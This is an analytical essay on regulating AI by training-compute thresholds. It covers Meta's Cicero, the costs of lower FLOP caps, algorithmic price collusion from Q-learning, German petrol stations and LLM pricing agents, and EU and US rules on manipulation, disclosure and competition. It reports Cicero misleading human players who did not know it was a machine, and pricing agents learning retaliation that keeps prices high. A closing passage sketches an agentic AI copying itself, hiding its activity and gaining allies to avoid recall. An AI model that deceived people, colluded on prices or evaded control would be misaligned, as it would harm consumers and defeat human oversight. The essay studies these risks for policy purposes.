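A system with general agency that was trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would be a counterexample to the treaties' caps. Cicero isn't one, because it has strategic skill without general agency. It would become one only if its skill transferred to other domains, and there is little sign of that.

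Cicero is still relevant to how exemptions from the caps are granted. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's technical body exempt activities it considers safe even from the 10^24 cap. Cicero shows that a specialised system can mislead people as part of its normal operation. If a company asked for an exemption to train a very large negotiating system on hundreds of bargaining games, the technical body should not assume the system is safe because it only negotiates. The body would need to ask how the system treats the people it deals with, and whether its training is varied enough to make it more general.

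### What it would cost to lower the line

Someone who still wants compute rules to reach Cicero could ask for a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The main cost is the number of other models it would cover. MIRI reports an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, compared with the 50 to 100 above 10^24. So lowering the line tenfold multiplied the number of models by somewhere between 1.7 and 3.3. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the same ratio holds at every step, the numbers look like this:

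| Threshold (FLOP) | Models in 2025 | Models by the end of 2028 | Chip rental for one run at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 103–306 | $7 million |
| 10^24 | 50–100 | 170–1,000 | $700,000 |
| 10^23 | 80–330 | 290–3,400 | $70,000 |
| 10^22 | 140–1,100 | 480–11,000 | $7,000 |

The two lower rows are extrapolations and probably underestimates. Epoch AI had listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by April 2024, and its lists miss many small models because few people announce such inexpensive training runs. Even so, a threshold at 10^22 FLOP would cover several times as many models as one at 10^25, and perhaps nearly forty times as many.

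The cost would depend on the duty. A short online form for every run above 10^22 FLOP would be a nuisance but affordable, and it might give regulators useful statistics. The European duties for the most capable models would cost much more. A week of a specialist's time would cost about as much as the training run itself, and proper testing takes much longer. University groups and small companies would bear most of this burden, while the largest developers would hardly notice it. Regulators would also have to find the few worrying systems among thousands of harmless ones, and FLOP counts would not help, because a harmless translation model can take as much compute to train as Cicero.

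Miotti's threshold of 10^21 FLOP is lower still. A single H100 running at full speed reaches it in twelve days and costs about $700 to rent for that time. A threshold this low is a strange way to regulate board-game programs, though it may be reasonable to someone who believes the alternative is human extinction.

A threshold of 10^22 FLOP might not even catch the next Cicero. Cicero exceeds it only because of its language model, and a developer could train a slightly smaller one or adapt one that another developer has released. Training the part of the planner that predicts human moves would take less than an hour on one H100 at full speed, and no regulator could review every training run that small. To cover narrow strategic systems with a compute threshold, a government would have to name the domain, as the US executive order did for biology. The threshold would then add little, because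 the law could apply to every system that bargains with people or tries to persuade them.

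## Harm from systems that stay narrow, and the rules that reach them

Version 3a of the argument is that a system can do harm even if it stays within one domain. Pricing software is a better example of this than Cicero, which only played a board game and was less persuasive than humans were. Very simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high in simulations, and there is good evidence that commercial software has raised profits at German petrol stations.

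### How simple programs learned to keep prices up

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices simultaneously. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms set prices only once, competition would bring the price to about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both would charge about 1.9. Each firm uses a program that chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. The programs start with no knowledge of the market and can't exchange messages.

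They use Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices the firms charged last time. There are 225 situations and 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

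In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the weight on the future δ is 0.95. Suppose a price has a score of 5.0, earns a profit of 0.30 and leads to a situation whose best score is 5.2. The new score is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

The last term makes high prices possible. Undercutting the rival earns more today, but if the rival then cuts its own price, the next situation has low scores. The formula lowers the score of the original price cut by part of that loss, and over many repetitions the program stops undercutting. To learn this, it has to try all its prices many times, so at first it chooses at random. In the main experiment it still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million.

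Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain, on a scale from 0% at competitive profits to 100% at monopoly profits. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and in more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money overall. When programs had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to the future, they priced almost competitively. The high prices therefore depended on learned retaliation, which is what economists mean by collusion.

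Training took a few seconds of processor time. Even at ten billion operations a second, that is less than 10^11 FLOP. Cicero's training used at least 200 billion times as much. A phone can do 10^11 operations in under a second, so a compute threshold low enough to cover these programs would cover practically every computer.

It is less clear whether firms could use such programs, because the programs learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to reach stable behavior, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning can find collusive strategies only on timescales too long to matter to firms. Training in a simulator beforehand helps only partly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about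 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Meta's Diplomacy agent DORA also had trouble with unfamiliar players.

### German petrol stations

The slow learning matters less in light of evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they have installed it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, explain the method in an article with the same main title. The team tracked four signs: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to the oil price and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks.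 About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that install software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, since a brand's head office may push the software for reasons unrelated to one station's neighbourhood. By this estimate, adoption raised margins (the gap between a station's price and its costs) by about 15%, and by much more for stations with local competitors than for those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all had adopted than when none had.

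If a station's margin is 10 cents a litre, a 15% rise in that margin adds 75 cents to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, and a 40% rise adds €2. Few drivers would notice, but the total over a whole country could be large.

After adopting the programs, stations became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow a price rise, which looks like the retaliation in the simulations. Still, Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. The researchers also couldn't tell how the programs worked or whether neighbouring stations had bought the same one. There is a good case that the programs caused harm, but it is uncertain whether they learned to collude on their own.

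### Language models as price setters

Language models can come to charge high prices without playing hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for both firms in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. The instructions asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging well above the competitive price.

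Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that profit came first, while another pointed out that a lower price usually brings more sales. Over 21 runs of each, the first version produced higher prices and close to monopoly profits. Agents given that version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held in later tests with GPT-5.2.

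GPT-4 is above the European compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a critic of compute limits needs an example with a smaller model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 and 14 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, a 14-billion-parameter model would need to train on about 120 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, over three times the number Alibaba reports for Qwen3. Keppo and colleagues told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and short-sighted ones to maximise immediate profit.

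| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One agent with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion largely broke down with five sellers or when the agents had different aims or data, both of which are common in real markets. A difference in model size had little effect, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices.

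In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the way a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model. In the market they studied, the products were identical and the cheaper seller got every customer. Agents that read the full record of both firms' prices and set a new price each period kept prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 periods, using a summary of their own profits, drifted towards the competitive price. Most of the older learning programs they tested also ended up at the competitive price, which suggests that Calvano and colleagues' result depends on using Q-learning.

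Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting prompts and models isn't enough to tell whether an agent will keep prices up. Training compute is an even weaker guide, since the same model can keep prices up in one case and not in another.

### Competition law in 2025 and 2026

Competition authorities have traditionally looked for communication between rivals. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that independently adopts pricing software doesn't break competition statutes in most jurisdictions, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations would therefore probably be legal, although they cause much of the harm that a cartel does.

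The law is easier to apply when competitors share a program or confidential data. The main American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when it sets rents, and could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement, which needed a court's approval, included no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

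Keppo and colleagues see their results on data access as support for the theory behind this case. The support is indirect, because they restricted one seller's data while the settlement restricts everyone's. But unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on the data a model can use at least targets something that affects prices.

Criminal law is less settled. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the department argued in March 2025 that competitors' joint use of a common pricing algorithm can be illegal in itself, without proof of its effects, even if they don't all use it in the same way. Daniel Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, discussed the subject in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Fish and colleagues quote him warning companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable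 doubt that competitors had agreed, according to another Mondaq summary.

After the speech, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the department had not yet brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool. Another firm, A&O Shearman, mentions a 2015 case that involved pricing algorithms, but its facts were quite different and it ended in a plea deal, so no court has tested the theory.

Several proposals would close the gap for programs that collude without any agreement. In 2018 Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of harm emerged, companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. It also considered making the software's suppliers liable. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that retaliate against price cuts.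 Calvano and colleagues point out that a court can order a company to hand over its algorithm for such tests, which is impossible with a manager's mind.

Testing is promising but difficult. Calvano and colleagues' programs nearly stopped cooperating when paired with new partners, so an inspector who tests one program alone could easily miss the cooperation. A useful test would probably have to include the programs that its competitors use, set up as they are in the real market.

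### Cicero's undisclosed trial

Cicero's league games raise a different problem because the 82 people who played against it didn't know they were negotiating with a machine. Users were told that the website took part in AI research and that some kinds of game allowed AI players, but not that Cicero was in their games. Bakhtin and colleagues say they didn't disclose this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected that players who knew about it would treat it differently, making the test of its skill unfair. Afterwards they informed all the players, asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations with Cicero, and offered a way to contact the researchers.

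The harm was small. The players lost some points in a game and perhaps felt foolish for trusting Cicero as an ally. Psychologists also sometimes withhold the purpose of an experiment and explain it later. But the researchers asked for consent only afterwards, so no player had a chance to decline the conversation. The concealment was also part of the experiment, because the researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human.

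Meta's second reason is also an argument for disclosure, because it depends on people behaving differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. That change in behavior may be unfair to the machine in a game, but someone deciding whether to send money to a stranger has good reason to want to know if the stranger is a machine.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that the same method of steering a language model could help teach someone a skill or defraud them. They called for more research on detecting machine-written text and on requiring bots to identify themselves before anyone used the technology outside games.

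### Manipulation, disclosure and high-risk systems

Two parts of the EU AI Act cover this kind of conduct regardless of training compute. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 for that duty to start.

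Consumer law adds a general ban on misleading customers, and fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. Some laws deal specifically with bots. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot that hides what it is in order to mislead someone into a purchase or influence a vote, neither of which Cicero did.

Park and colleagues, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, wanted to go further and treat any AI system capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable by default. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test for deception, keep logs, provide for human oversight, report incidents to regulators, and delay release until reliable tests showed that the system was trustworthy. Park and colleagues also proposed "bot-or-not" laws requiring chatbots to introduce themselves as AI and companies to label AI-made images and videos.

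| Rule | Pricing software | Cicero's trial | Automated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Hardly ever | No, too little harm | Yes |
| Duty to disclose AI | No, it doesn't talk to people | Yes, unless a research exemption applies | Yes, but fraudsters will ignore it |
| Competition law | If rivals agree or share data | No | No |
| Consumer and criminal law | Only if it misleads buyers | Probably not | Yes |
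| Deceptive systems as high-risk (proposed) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

Pricing software is the hardest to regulate because it can harm customers without deceiving them. A driver can pay too much for petrol even when the posted price is accurate. Rules against deception therefore don't replace competition law, which doesn't currently cover programs that learn independently to keep prices high.

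Disclosure duties are hard to enforce against fraudsters, who already ignore the criminal law and won't label each message. The duties mainly affect legitimate companies, such as a shop whose sales assistant is a chatbot, and they may help the public learn when to be suspicious. Park and colleagues accept that dishonest users would remove labels, and also suggest measures such as hidden statistical watermarks in AI text and digital signatures that prove who created a picture.

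The high-risk proposal covers the most systems, and probably too many. Park and colleagues' definition of deception includes chatbots that repeat common myths and poker programs that bluff. If "capable of deception" means that, nearly every general language model would be high-risk, along with many harmless games. EU lawmakers chose narrower rules. The Commission's original ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and only where these were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The final Act added deceptive techniques, but its ban applies only if the harm is significant.

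Park and colleagues anticipate the objection that a game-playing system can be exempt from such rules because it only plays a game. They reply that the research behind Cicero could contribute to later deceptive products, and that an ethics board might have asked Meta to choose a cooperative game instead. This is a fair point about Cicero's methods, which others can reuse even though its skill doesn't transfer. But it is a stronger reason to review the research than to treat a Diplomacy program like a system that screens job applicants.

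### Whether rules on use come too late

Supporters of compute caps have a good reason not to rely on rules like these, because fines and lawsuits usually follow the harm and only work if someone can still stop the system. An AI with general agency might have copied itself to other computers, hidden its activities or gained human allies by the time a court ruled against it. If it can't be recalled, the regulator has to act before anyone trains it.

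A narrow system can't escape in this way. A pricing program doesn't represent the computer it runs on, let alone the possibility that somebody might turn it off. Its owner can be found and has assets, so customers can in principle be repaid the money they lost. The owner can also quickly go back to setting prices by hand. Rules on use are a reasonable main defence for this kind of system.

These rules can still be slow. The final version of the study of German petrol stations appeared seven years after the pricing software spread, and drivers can't claim back the extra they paid if nobody broke a law. Advance testing or a register of pricing software would shorten the delay. Once someone has published software for fraud, others can keep copies for years. But people have to run those copies, so the police face much the same problem as with other criminal software.

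The objection does apply to narrow systems that can cause irreversible harm. A model that helps someone design a dangerous virus may have no goals or awareness of its situation, and its owner may be able to switch it off at once, but nobody can recall the virus once it spreads. Such a model needs checks before release, and perhaps before training, however little compute it takes. Because the danger comes from what the model can do in its field, the checks should be specific to that field, as the lower American compute threshold for biological models was.
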